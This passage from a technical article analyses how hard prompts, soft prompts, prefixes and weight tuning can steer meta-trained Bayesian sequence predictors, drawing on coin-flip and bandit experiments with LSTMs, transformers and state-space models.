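Another natural description of the same machine uses the number of flips $n$ and the share $r$ that were heads. Each flip raises $n$ by one and changes $r$ by $(x-r)/(n+1)$, where $x$ is 1 for a head and 0 for a tail. The readout becomes $(nr+1)/(n+2)$.

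Changing the pretraining prior can change a predictor's starting state without changing its update rule. In the 2023 paper, the coins come from a prior that favours extreme biases. The matching Bayes predictor for a single coin is the KT estimator, which gives heads a probability of $(h+\tfrac12)/(h+t+1)$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. After one head it predicts 0.75, where Laplace's rule predicts 0.67. Both can be implemented by a machine that keeps two numbers $a$ and $b$, predicts heads with probability $a/(a+b)$, and adds one to $a$ after each head or to $b$ after each tail. The machine follows Laplace's rule if both numbers start at 1, and the KT estimator if both start at $\tfrac12$. A prefix that could lower each number by a half would therefore turn the Laplace predictor into the KT estimator. No hard prompt can do this, because real flips only add to the numbers.

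A hard prompt $s$ replaces an ideal predictor's prior over tasks with a posterior. A task with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any hard prompt. The prompt can change the relative weights of the other tasks only by multiplying each weight by $P(s \mid \tau)$, the probability of the token sequence $s$ under task $\tau$. For the random coin, this factor is always $\theta^a(1-\theta)^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers.

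### What trained networks do

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* had predicted on theoretical grounds that trained networks would contain such machines. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained ten LSTMs on each of 14 kinds of task with known ideal solutions: ten prediction tasks, including coins and Gaussian sources, and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two uncertain payoffs. The trained networks behaved in a way virtually indistinguishable from the ideal.

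Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal computations of the LSTM and the ideal predictor. One state machine simulates another if a single map between their states preserves both the transitions and the outputs. They used a small neural network to fit such a map in each direction. Mapping the LSTM's states to the ideal predictor's worked well, and the outputs agreed closely, but the reverse map sometimes failed. They attribute this to the LSTM having more states than it needs. For example, head-tail-head and tail-head-head give the ideal predictor the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states.

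The test also has a weakness that applies to other studies of network states. The LSTM's states often matched the ideal ones about as well before training as after. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a random recurrent network gives nearly every history a distinct memory state, and that a fitted map can recover the counts from that state. Agreement in outputs is therefore better evidence of a learned Bayesian update than the presence of the counts in the states.

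The 2023 experiments made the inference harder by changing the coin at unannounced points in sequences of 256 flips, so a good predictor had to infer when to discard old evidence. Exact Bayesian algorithms were available for comparison on two of the switching patterns. The best run of each architecture, including transformers and LSTMs, came close to the exact algorithm, though plain recurrent networks had a slightly larger error on one pattern.

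When the switching pattern changed after training, networks trained on one pattern predicted about as well as the exact algorithm for that pattern, which no longer matched the data. They had learned the algorithm's prior and made the same mistakes. Pretraining on a changing coin also produces a different update rule from pretraining on a fixed one, although both use the same two tokens. On sequences of up to 4,096 flips, performance worsened for every architecture but did not collapse.

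*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) applies the approach to a far broader source by training networks on the outputs of universal Turing machines. The aim is to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that weighs every computer program that could have produced the data. According to Genewein and colleagues, the networks reached Bayes-optimality on the outputs of short programs for a simple machine. This is a long way from full Solomonoff induction, which no computer can calculate, so experiments can't use it as an exact benchmark.

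### The shape of the state

In 2025 experiments on the random coin, Genewein and colleagues examined the state of their pretrained LSTM and transformer by recording activations over many sequences and projecting them onto two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. In both networks, one component followed the number of flips read and the other the ratio of heads to tails. These quantities carry the same information as the counts of heads and tails, so the main variation in the state matches what Laplace's rule requires.

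The evidence is weaker for the transformer than for the LSTM. The transformer's input includes a code for each position, so its activations would contain the step number even if it had not learned to count. An attention head that weighted all earlier flips equally would also directly compute the fraction that came up heads. Neither plot shows how the readout uses the two components, although the networks' accurate predictions suggest that it uses them roughly correctly.

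Transformers trained on hidden Markov models give a more demanding test. Here the network has to track a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each token has a fixed rule for moving that point. Applying these rules repeatedly can trace out a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports finding that fractal in a trained network's residual stream, the vector that the layers successively modify at each position. When the residual stream was recorded for all inputs and positions, a linear projection onto two dimensions closely resembled the predicted pattern. Networks with a more accurate version of the pattern also had a lower loss.

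For an ideal predictor of this source, each point in the fractal is a belief that some hard prompt produces, and the gaps are beliefs that no hard prompt comes near. A soft prompt might put the network's state in a gap, which the linear layout makes easier to imagine, but pretraining never tested the update rule there.

### Doubts about large language models

Nobody can calculate the Bayes predictor for ordinary text, so researchers cannot repeat these comparisons on a language model. They can test properties that a Bayes predictor should have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, chose one that holds for any Bayesian model of exchangeable data, the martingale property:

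$$p(x_{n+1} = z \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+k} = z \mid x_{1:n}) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 1.$$

After one head, Laplace's rule gives the second flip a 0.667 chance of heads. If the predictor generates the second flip itself, its prediction for the third is 0.75 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. The average is $0.667 \times 0.75 + 0.333 \times 0.5 = 0.667$, the same as the prediction for the second flip. Generated data contain no new evidence, so on average they should not change the prediction. Falck and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial where a language model fills in the results of patients not yet observed. If generated results do shift the model's predictions on average, its forecast for a given patient can depend on the order in which it fills in the others.

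The paper tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families on three synthetic problems. The property held on short continuations, but the predictions drifted on longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian model's would. The paper concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is too broad if "Bayesian" means close to the Bayes predictor for the pretraining mixture. The martingale property follows from exchangeability, and text is not exchangeable. For example, the two-coin mixture could be changed so that there is a one in ten chance of drawing a new coin before each flip. After ten heads, the Bayes predictor for this source gives the next flip a 0.76 chance of heads, but the flip ten places later only 0.59, because the coin may have changed by then. This predictor fails the martingale test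 even though it is optimal for its source. The 2023 study used changing coins partly because documents often switch topic without warning, so a model of text should allow for such changes.

This doesn't show that the drift in the language models has that cause. Whatever the cause, someone who puts fifty independent examples in a prompt cannot assume that the model will combine them the way an ideal predictor combines coin flips.

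In their 2025 paper, Genewein and colleagues accept that limited data, limited capacity, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs may keep large models from reaching the Bayesian ideal, but argue that models should get closer to it as they improve. The derivation supports this for the loss on pretraining text, but does not cover the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, which uses other objectives and changes the weights again. Wenliang and colleagues, who presented their work on coin predictors at a 2026 conference, set aside most effects of such training and warn that their results cannot accurately predict the behaviour of full-scale models.

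The Bayesian account is well supported for small networks on known sources but remains a hypothesis for large language models. The argument about prefixes still applies to language models, because their weights fix an update rule and a readout whether or not these approximate Bayes' rule. But the argument loses some precision, because without that approximation we can no longer treat the states that hard prompts reach as posteriors over pretraining tasks.

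### Which states each method can reach

Adaptation methods differ in how freely they can set a model's state, but only weight tuning changes how the model updates that state and turns it into predictions.

| Method | What it sets | States it can reach | Update and readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | Tokens | Those that real token sequences produce | Fixed |
| Soft prompt | Vectors at the embedding layer | Those that the forward pass computes from such vectors | Fixed |
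| Layer-wise prefix | Stored keys and values at every layer | Any stored contents at the prefix positions | Fixed |
| Weight tuning | Weights | Those that the altered network computes from its input | Changed |

Soft prompts and layer-wise prefixes differ greatly in a deep transformer. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At each position it stores a key and a value in every layer, which makes 262,144 numbers in all. A soft prompt sets only 4,096 numbers per position, and the frozen layers compute the keys and values from them, so those in the upper layers cannot vary independently of those below. A layer-wise prefix sets all the keys and values directly, and can set them to combinations that no input to the model could produce.

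The forward pass also limits soft prompts in recurrent networks. An LSTM stores part of its state in cells, and its gates limit each input to increasing a cell's magnitude by less than 1. If the cells start at zero, a prefix of six vectors leaves every cell between −6 and 6, however large the numbers in the prefix are. Such a prefix could not reach a target that requires a cell value of 20.

Weight tuning can change the update or the readout alone. In the 2025 coin experiments, one variant trains only the embedding, which changes how each token affects the state, and another trains only the final layer, which changes how the network turns its state into probabilities. LoRA, applied to the transformer's attention layer, changes how the network forms and combines the stored keys and values. All of these changes take effect at every token of the sequence, whereas a prefix can act only through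 the state it leaves behind.

### Prefixes as initial states

In a recurrent model, a prefix amounts to a choice of initial state. The equivalence is easiest to write down for state-space models, a family of recurrent networks with a simple update that includes the language model Mamba. In S4, an early version, each channel holds a state vector $h_t$ and follows

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t,$$

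where $x_t$ is the channel's input, $y_t$ its output, and $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ are fixed after training. Galim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models*, show that for any prefix there is an initial state with the same effect. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, write the effect out. If the model would have been in state $h_t$ without a prefix, it is now in state

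$$\hat{h}_t = h_t + \bar{A}^t h_{\text{prefix}}.$$

Within one S4 layer, the prefix adds $C\bar{A}^t h_{\text{prefix}}$ to the output at step $t$. This term does not depend on any token read after the prefix, so the prefix cannot change how the layer responds to those tokens. Stacking layers with nonlinear steps between them removes this restriction, because a later layer can respond differently to a shifted input.

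The correction also tends to fade. If an entry of $\bar{A}$ is 0.9, only about half a percent of the prefix's contribution through that entry is left after 50 tokens. A perfect counter would have an entry of exactly 1, so its starting offset would never fade, though it would matter less as the counts grew. In Mamba, $\bar{A}$ varies with the input, so the tokens influence how quickly the prefix's contribution fades.

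Since a prefix has an equivalent initial state, one can train that state directly instead. Kang and colleagues compared the options on pretrained Mamba models. On Spider, which tests turning questions into database queries, soft prompts scored 43.6, layer-wise prefixes 39.7 and a trained initial state 51.8. None of these methods changes the update rule, so the prefixes must have scored lower either because they could not reach the better states or because training did not find prefixes that do.

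The paper's own method adds a trained constant to the state each time the model reads it out but doesn't change the stored state, so in effect it adjusts the readout. It uses the same number of trained parameters as training the initial state. On Spider it scored 57.4, slightly above LoRA's 56.3 but below full fine-tuning's 66.2. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 78.5, only about one point above the 77.4 from training the initial state, while full fine-tuning scored 80.5.

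These results concern the update rule that Mamba learned in pretraining. An initial state can do far more if the weights are set up to run it as a program. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) constructs recurrent networks, including LSTMs, that can be prompted to approximate any function in a broad class.

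## Single tasks inside the pretraining distribution

The easiest target for a prefix is a single task that pretraining already covers. An ideal predictor gives that task some weight from the start, so a prompt only has to raise it. Genewein and colleagues argue that a long enough hard prompt can do this. The required length is a serious restriction in practice, but their experiments suggest that a short soft prompt can avoid it.

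### The condition and its proof

The condition has two parts:

$$P^{\mathrm{Target}}(\tau) = \delta(\tau = \tau^*) \quad\text{and}\quad P^{\mathrm{Pre}}(\tau^*) > 0.$$

The target must consist of one task, $\tau^*$, and pretraining must have given that task some probability. For a large enough $L$, there is then a hard prompt $s_{1:L}$ after which

$$\xi^{\mathrm{Pre}}(x_{1:N} \mid s_{1:L}) \approx P(x_{1:N} \mid \tau^*).$$

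Genewein and colleagues sketch a short proof. If a prompt moves nearly all the posterior weight to $\tau^*$, the predictor's average over tasks nearly equals the prediction of $\tau^*$. Expected log loss on the target is lowest when the predictor's distribution matches the target's, so a search for the prompt with the lowest loss will find such a prompt if one exists.

The sketch assumes that some prompt concentrates the posterior. The regret bound of $\log(1/w)$ removes the need for this assumption when $\tau^*$ has prior probability $w$ and generates each token independently, like a sequence of coin flips. If a long sequence drawn from $\tau^*$ is cut into $m$ blocks of $N$ tokens, the predictor's expected divergences from $\tau^*$ on these blocks add up to at most $\log(1/w)$ for any $m$. At least one block therefore has an expected divergence of at most $\log(1/w)/m$, and the tokens before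 that block can serve as a prompt. The expected divergence is an average over possible prompts, so at least one prompt has a divergence no larger than this bound, which can be made as small as desired by increasing $m$.

The guarantee is very loose. For a predictor pretrained on an even mixture of two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.2 and 0.7, the bound on the prompt length needed to bring the divergence from the second coin to at most 0.01 nats over 50 flips is 3,450 flips. But a prompt of four heads is enough. It raises the odds of the second coin to 150 to 1, so the regret from then on cannot exceed $\log(1 + 1/150)$, or 0.007 nats, on sequences of any length.

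The random coin needs separate treatment because no exact bias has a positive probability under a uniform prior. The condition has to refer to the density around the target bias instead. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, with $n = h + t$, the posterior over the bias has variance

$$\frac{(h+1)(t+1)}{(n+2)^2(n+3)} < \frac{1}{4n}.$$

Any long prompt therefore narrows the posterior around its fraction of heads, such as 0.2 if one flip in five is heads. The pretraining sample need not include a bias of exactly 0.2, as long as the network learned from biases around it.

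A longer prompt cannot make up for a pretraining distribution that excludes the target task. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tested small transformers on a coin of bias 0.4. For an ideal predictor with a uniform prior over biases, the regret per flip shrinks to zero as the number of flips grows. Transformers trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases stayed within 0.009 bits (0.006 nats) of the ideal regrets. An ideal predictor that allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8 eventually settles on 0.2 and keeps losing 0.105 nats per flip.

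### How long the prompt has to be

For the ideal random-coin predictor and the single coin of bias 0.2, the excess loss can be calculated exactly:

| Hard prompt | First prediction | Excess loss on first flip (nats) | Excess loss over 50 flips (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.193 | 1.48 |
| Three tails | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| One head, five tails | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.57 |
| 19 heads, 79 tails | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

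The best six-flip prompt is one head and five tails, in any order. It removes most of the error on the first flip after the prompt but leaves the predictor uncertain about the bias, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.14. Another head would move the prediction from 0.25 to 0.33 and another tail would move it to 0.22, although for this target both changes are responses to noise.

A prompt of three tails makes the first prediction exactly right, but it does worse over 50 flips because it leaves the predictor even less certain. A good prompt has to make the prediction correct and also keep later flips from changing it much, and these two aims conflict for prompts of up to six flips.

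For longer prompts with the right ratio, a simple approximation shows how the excess loss depends on length. Let $M$ be the number of flips in the prompt plus the two that Laplace's rule adds. After $n$ further flips, random variation in those flips costs the predictor about $n/2(M+n)^2$ nats on the next one. Summing over $N$ flips gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\left[\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N}{M}\right) - \frac{N}{M+N}\right].$$

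Reducing the excess loss to 0.01 nats over 50 flips takes a prompt of about 215 flips, roughly four times the length of the sequence. This ratio stays about the same for longer sequences, so no fixed prompt can keep the excess loss below a given tolerance as the sequence grows. For the predictor pretrained on only two coins, a prompt of four heads is enough at any length. This difference between continuous and discrete pretraining distributions is easy to miss in the phrase "large enough $L$".

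Prompt length is a further problem for trained networks. The networks in the coin experiments were pretrained on sequences of only 100 flips, so a prompt of 215 flips would be more than twice as long as any sequence they were trained on. If the prompt and the 50 flips after it have to fit into 100 positions, even an ideal predictor still has an excess loss of about 0.1 nats.

### How six vectors could count for hundreds of flips

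A soft prompt doesn't have to supply evidence one flip at a time. If it could set the predictor's two counts directly, it could set them to 200 heads and 800 tails. The first prediction would then be 0.20, one more head would raise it only to 0.2008, and the excess loss over 50 flips would be below 0.001 nats. Fractional counts would also let the prompt match the target ratio exactly, but the size of the counts matters more. With only six flips' worth of evidence, even the best split between heads and tails leaves an excess loss of about 0.56 nats over 50 flips.

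Both architectures could produce such an effect. Each input can add less than 1 to the magnitude of an LSTM cell, but an ordinary flip may add much less than that. If a counting cell grew by 0.02 per flip, six inputs near the limit could move it as far as about 300 flips would. In a transformer, six prefix vectors that each received 16 times the attention weight of an ordinary flip would together have the weight of 96 flips. Attention weights are exponential in a position's score, so each prefix vector would need a score only 2.8 higher than a flip's.

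These are possible mechanisms, and Genewein and colleagues do not establish which one their networks use. A soft prompt might instead push the network into a state where its prediction stays at 0.2 regardless of the flips that follow. This would work equally well for the single coin, because the ideal predictor also ignores the flips. Flips from a different coin would distinguish the two explanations. After 100 flips from a coin of bias 0.8, a predictor that started with the equivalent of 20 heads and 80 tails would move to about 0.50, while one with a fixed prediction would remain at 0.2.

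### The single-coin experiment

Genewein and colleagues used two small networks, an LSTM with one hidden layer of width 128 and a transformer with one attention layer, four heads and an output width of 128. Every sequence starts with a vector of zeros, placed before any prefix, so that the network can predict the first flip.

Pretraining took 1,000 gradient steps, each on 256 random-coin sequences of 100 flips. The authors then tuned each network to the coin of bias 0.2, again for 1,000 steps of 256 sequences, but with 50 flips per sequence. They tried all 64 hard prompts and trained the other prefixes by gradient descent. They measured cumulative regret on the same 2,048 sequences of 200 flips for every method.

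The experiment compared hard prompts, simplex prefixes (blends of heads and tails), real prefixes and soft prompts, all of length six, with five forms of weight tuning. Four of these changed only the embedding, only the readout, both, or all the weights. The fifth, LoRA, added matrices of rank four to the transformer's attention layer. The comparison also included untuned networks, with and without random prefixes, and the calculated regret of three ideal predictors: one for the target, one for the random coin, and one for the random coin with its best six-flip prompt.

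Among the prefixes, only the soft prompt reached the optimum, and it did so in both architectures. It beat the best hard prompt of the same length, which confirms that freely chosen vectors can do more than the same number of tokens. Its predictions became only slightly worse between flip 50 and flip 200, so it still worked well beyond the length used in tuning. Most forms of weight tuning also performed very well. On the two-coin mixture, soft prompting fell short of the optimum.

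The simplex prefixes may fail because the networks treat a blend as a fractional flip, in which case six blends carry no more evidence than six flips. Real prefixes can use larger numbers, but their vectors stay in a plane of the embedding space. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt's advantage may come from the dimensions outside that plane. They note that large language models, unlike these networks, usually have more tokens in their vocabulary than embedding dimensions. If the token embeddings span the whole space, a real prefix can produce any vector that a soft prompt can.

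The authors repeated each tuning run ten times, varying the tuning data and the starting prefix but not the pretrained network, and reported medians and quartiles. The repetitions show that tuning is reliable on these particular networks. They give less evidence about whether another pretraining run would produce a network that is equally easy to steer. That could matter because networks with the same predictions can have different internal states.

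Each gradient-based run also used far more tuning data than it takes to estimate a coin's bias closely, with 12.8 million flips from one coin where a few thousand would do. The experiment therefore tests what a soft prompt can achieve, but not how much data is needed to find one. Genewein and colleagues propose that, with enough data, it may be better to distil a large set of examples into a tuned soft prefix than to place them all in the context.

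### The best hard prompts may not resemble the task

Wenliang and colleagues studied only hard prompts and searched them exhaustively. They used ideal predictors and six neural architectures, with 30 trained networks per architecture for each coin source. For each combination of pretraining source and target, they varied the maximum prompt length, the length of the sequences to predict and the amount of target data.

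For the random coin, the best prompt for predicting a long sequence has a share of heads close to the target bias. With a target bias of 0.7 and at most ten flips in the prompt, the best prompt for predicting ten further flips is seven heads and three tails. For predicting only one flip, it is six heads and two tails, because Laplace's rule then gives exactly 0.7. If the pretraining prior favours tails, the prompt can need extra heads to offset it. Under one such prior, the best prompt of up to 50 flips for predicting the next 100 has 72% heads.

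When pretraining covers only coins of bias 0.2 and 0.7, the best prompt for the 0.7 coin is all heads, which does not match the coin's typical output, since it produces ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 3.5 and each tail by 0.375, so ten heads give odds of about 276,000 to 1. Seven heads and three tails give only 339 to 1, less than the 525 to 1 from five heads.

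In the same setting, a target bias of 0.6 lies outside the pretraining distribution, and the best prompts are harder to interpret. To predict one flip, the best prompt has two heads and one tail when the limit is between three and nine flips. At a limit of ten, it changes to five of each and stays the same until the limit reaches 35. These prompts weight the two coins so that their average bias is close to 0.6. Further flips from the target shift the weight toward the coin of bias 0.7, so the predictor eventually settles on that coin and loses about 0.023 nats per flip.

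Wenliang and colleagues also tried sources whose bias alternates at regular intervals. Ordinary samples from the target had to be three to eight times as long as the best 15-token prompt to achieve the same log loss. A well-chosen hard prompt can therefore be much shorter than an ordinary sample, even though it is limited to real tokens, but exhaustive search becomes impossible for long prompts or large vocabularies.

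### Finding the best prompt from limited data

An actual search has only a sample from the target, and the prompt with the lowest loss on that sample may not be the best one overall. More data do not always help. Suppose that the predictor knows the coins of bias 0.2 and 0.7, the target is the second coin, and the prompt can have at most five flips. The correct choice is five heads. If each target sequence is a single flip, Wenliang and colleagues' formula for the chance of finding that prompt gives:

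| Target flips in the sample | Chance of choosing five heads |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 68% |

After a prompt of five heads, the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.699, compared with 0.697 after four. The search therefore selects the longer prompt only if more than about 69.8% of the sampled flips are heads. In a sample of ten, seven heads are enough, while six lead the search to a prompt of two heads and one tail. Larger samples bring the observed share closer to 70%, but at first they also allow many results just below the threshold.

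The error hardly affects performance here, since the predictions after four and five heads are almost the same. But it matters if someone tries to infer what the model has learned from the chosen prompt. Two searches on the same model can return quite different prompts with nearly equal losses, and Wenliang and colleagues report similar instability in their tests on language models. For the random coin, the best prompt stands out more clearly, and both more data and longer sequences generally make it easier to find.

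Searches on trained networks may also disagree partly because the networks' best prompts differ. Wenliang and colleagues count a prompt as correct if it has the same numbers of heads and tails as the best prompt for the ideal predictor. But a network that is near-optimal on average over pretraining can still differ slightly from the ideal predictor on a particular task, and can even outperform it there. The network's best prompt may then differ from the ideal predictor's, so a mismatch does not always mean that the search failed.

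### Why expert demonstrations can be poor prompts

A common way to prompt a model for expert behaviour is to show it what an expert did. Wenliang and colleagues tested this on a two-armed bandit whose arms pay out with unknown probabilities. Their pretraining data came from agents of varying skill. The most skilled used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payout rate for each arm based on the evidence so far and picks the arm with the higher rate. Less skilled agents gave the evidence less weight, and the least skilled chose at random.

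Each pretraining sequence began with eight choices and their rewards, followed by a separator and 300 more choices by an agent of the same skill on a new pair of arms. The opening segment could therefore contain information about the agent's skill but not about the new arms. After pretraining, the authors searched all 65,536 possible opening segments for those that led the predictor to earn the most reward on new bandits, so "optimal" here refers to reward, not log loss.

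The best prompts contain almost no exploration. They show one unrewarded try of one arm, then seven choices of the other. The first six of those seven choices are rewarded, and the result of the last makes no difference. Average demonstrations from the most skilled agent earned less than these prompts, and even less than a handwritten prompt that always exploited one arm. A handwritten prompt with as much exploration as possible did worst.

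The pretraining distribution explains this result. A Thompson sampler that has seen one failure on the first arm chooses the other arm with probability $2/3$, and each further reward makes it more likely to stay. It makes all seven choices with probability $5/12$, compared with $1/128$ for an agent that chooses at random. The prompt is therefore about 53 times as likely under the most skilled agent as under the random one. When two arms have almost equal average rewards, an expert switches between them much as a random agent would, so a good demonstration may provide little evidence of skill.

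Longer expert demonstrations matched the optimal prompt's reward with about four times as many tokens, as the positive result would lead one to expect for a skill level that pretraining covered. The comparison used the average demonstration. Wenliang and colleagues acknowledge that people usually select among prompts, which would narrow the gap. A simple way to select would be to choose demonstrations in which one arm is obviously better, because the expert's choices are then easiest to tell from chance.

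## Mixtures of tasks as targets

A soft prompt can make a network pretrained on the random coin near-optimal for the coin of bias 0.2, and by symmetry another should do the same for the coin of bias 0.8. For a source that uses either coin with equal probability, the Bayes predictor considers only those two biases. A predictor pretrained on the random coin considers every bias, and prompting it with real flips cannot rule out the biases in between while keeping both 0.2 and 0.8 plausible.

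### What the obvious prompts do

Someone who wanted to prompt for the two-coin mixture might show the predictor flips from one coin, or flips from both. For the ideal random-coin predictor, the regret over the next 50 flips is easy to calculate:

| Hard prompt | Regret if the coin has bias 0.2 (nats) | Regret if the coin has bias 0.8 (nats) | Average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
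| One head, one tail | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 10 heads, 40 tails | 0.10 | 19.2 | 9.7 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The prompt of 10 heads and 40 tails works very well for one coin and very badly for the other. Combining 50 typical flips from each coin gives about 50 heads and 50 tails. The predictor treats this as strong evidence for a fair coin, which the target never uses. All three prompts do worse than no prompt, while the mixture's own Bayes predictor has a regret of only 0.69 nats.

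### Why the posterior keeps one peak

Genewein and colleagues give two reasons why a prompt cannot produce the mixture. One relies on log-concavity. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, one that never curves upwards. For a prior density $w(\theta)$ over the bias, the log posterior after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is

$$\log w(\theta \mid x) = \log w(\theta) + h\log\theta + t\log(1-\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

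The two terms from the flips are concave. For the random coin, $\log w(\theta)$ is zero everywhere, so it is concave too. A sum of concave functions is concave, so the log posterior cannot fall and then rise again, as it would have to do to have two peaks. The posterior therefore has a single peak after any prompt, though the peak may have a flat top, and the uniform prior is flat everywhere. *Inference for the mode of a log-concave density* (2016) notes that log-concave densities on the real line have been well known to have one peak since Ibragimov's work in 1956.

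This argument requires a log-concave prior. The prior behind the KT estimator is not log-concave, because it is highest at biases of 0 and 1. However, the posterior becomes log-concave once one head and one tail have been observed.

The other reason is that posteriors usually collapse. Genewein and colleagues show that long prompts narrow the posterior under many other priors, as they do for the random coin. The prior only has to give some weight to every interval around the prompt's share of heads. The posterior then has nearly all its weight close to one bias, though that bias can keep changing as the prompt grows, because the share of heads need not settle down.

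The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives the shape and rate of the collapse. Under suitable conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) proves general versions for log-concave priors and log-likelihoods that are concave in the parameter. These versions cover misspecified models, where the prior leaves out the parameter value that fits the data best, so the posterior can collapse even when the model fits the data poorly.

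Log-concavity rules out two peaks at any prompt length but only for some priors, while collapse applies to a wider range of priors but only to long prompts. Genewein and colleagues' conclusion from collapse, that a prompt can be optimal only for a single pretraining task, holds in the limit of long prompts but is too strong for prompts of ordinary length. If a target draws its coins from a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 5, a prompt of two heads and four tails turns the ideal random-coin predictor into the exact Bayes predictor for that target, which is a mixture of infinitely many tasks. The two-coin mixture is out of reach because its weight is split between two separate coin biases, not merely because it contains more than one task.

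### Why a different posterior cannot give the same predictions

An optimal prefix has to match the target's sequence probabilities, which a single-peaked Beta posterior cannot do when the target is the two-coin mixture. By de Finetti's theorem, any exchangeable distribution over unlimited sequences of flips is an average over coins of different bias, and only one set of weights on the biases (the mixing measure) can produce it. A Beta posterior spreads its weight continuously over all biases between 0 and 1, while the two-coin mixture puts half its weight on each of two biases. Since the mixing measures differ, the sequence distributions must differ as well.

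For this target, four flips are enough to establish the difference. Suppose that some mixing measure $\mu$ gives every sequence of four flips the same probability as the two-coin mixture, and consider

$$\int (\theta-0.2)^2(\theta-0.8)^2\,d\mu(\theta).$$

Expanding the product gives powers of $\theta$ up to the fourth. The probabilities of four-flip sequences determine the averages of all these powers; for example, the average of $\theta^4$ is the probability of four heads. The integral must therefore have the same value under $\mu$ as under the two-coin mixture, where it is zero. Since the integrand is positive everywhere except at 0.2 and 0.8, $\mu$ must put all its weight on those two biases. The probability of heads on the first flip then fixes the weights at one half each. This is why a two-count predictor with fractional starting counts can match the mixture over three flips but must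 fail on the fourth.

The variance of the bias is 0.083 for the random coin and 0.09 for the two-coin mixture. Matching even the first two flips of the mixture therefore requires a posterior slightly wider than the uniform prior, but every hard prompt consists of real flips, which make the posterior narrower.

### How much the single peak costs

A failure to match exactly would matter little if the predictor could come close. The regret shows that it cannot. The random-coin predictor's divergence from the mixture was $\log(N+1)$ minus the entropy of the number of heads. Its regret has the same form, but with the entropy for a single known coin:

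$$\log(N+1) - H\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(N, 0.2)\big).$$

The value is the same for the coin of bias 0.8. For the mixture's own Bayes predictor, the regret never exceeds $\log 2$.

| Number of flips | Regret of the unprompted random-coin predictor (nats) | Regret of the mixture's Bayes predictor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 2.15 | 0.69 |

After 50 flips, the mixture's predictor has almost always identified the coin and incurs no further excess loss from uncertainty about its bias. The random-coin predictor still incurs some because it is still refining its estimate of the bias.

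To see how far a better posterior could reduce this regret, take a predictor that averages over coins with weight density $w$. Over a long sequence from a coin of bias $\theta$, its regret is approximately

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{N}{2\pi e\,\theta(1-\theta)} - \log w(\theta).$$

Only the last term depends on $w$. On the two-coin mixture, a posterior's regret is therefore lower than the uniform density's by the average of $\log w(0.2)$ and $\log w(0.8)$. This difference doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, although the regret does.

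Log-concavity limits the saving further. The area under a log-concave density between 0.2 and 0.8 is at least 0.6 times the geometric mean of its values at those two points. The total area is 1, so the geometric mean is at most 1/0.6, and the saving is at most $\log(1/0.6)$, about 0.51 nats. Over 200 flips, the unprompted predictor is 1.46 nats worse than the mixture's Bayes predictor. Any single log-concave posterior would leave most of that gap, and the gap would keep growing on longer sequences.

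The same formula accounts for the hard prompts that Wenliang and colleagues found by exhaustive search. They looked for the best prompt of up to 100 flips to predict the next 100 from various pairs of coins, each pair with equal weights:

| Biases of the two coins | Best hard prompt |
|---|---|
| 2/5 and 3/5 | 11 heads, 11 tails |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 3 heads, 3 tails |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 head, 1 tail |
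| 1/5 and 4/5 | Empty |
| 1/5 and 2/5 | 5 heads, 13 tails |

Wenliang and colleagues explain the pattern by how concentrated the posterior should be. If the coins are similar, a moderately narrow posterior covers both. If they are far apart, the best prompt leaves the posterior as broad as possible. A prompt of one head and one tail multiplies the density at a bias $\theta$ by $6\theta(1-\theta)$. This factor is 1.125 for the biases 1/4 and 3/4, so the prompt helps slightly, but only 0.96 for 1/5 and 4/5, so it hurts. For pairs placed symmetrically around one half, the prompt stops helping once the biases are farther apart than about 0.21 and 0.79. The two coins in the experiment of Genewein and colleagues are just past this point, so no hard prompt brings an ideal predictor closer to that target.

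The share of heads in these prompts is close to the average bias of the two coins, but the prompts don't reveal that there are two coins or what their biases are. For example, a prompt of three heads and three tails looks like a short sample from a fair coin. Prompts found on trained networks mostly followed the same trends, though they matched the ideal predictor's prompts less closely than they did for single coins.

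### The two-coin experiment

Genewein and colleagues also tuned their pretrained LSTM and transformer to the mixture, using the same methods and sequence lengths as for the single coin. No type of six-position prefix matched the regret of the mixture's Bayes predictor on either network. The soft prompt, which had reached the optimum for the single coin, was again the best prefix and improved on the untuned network.

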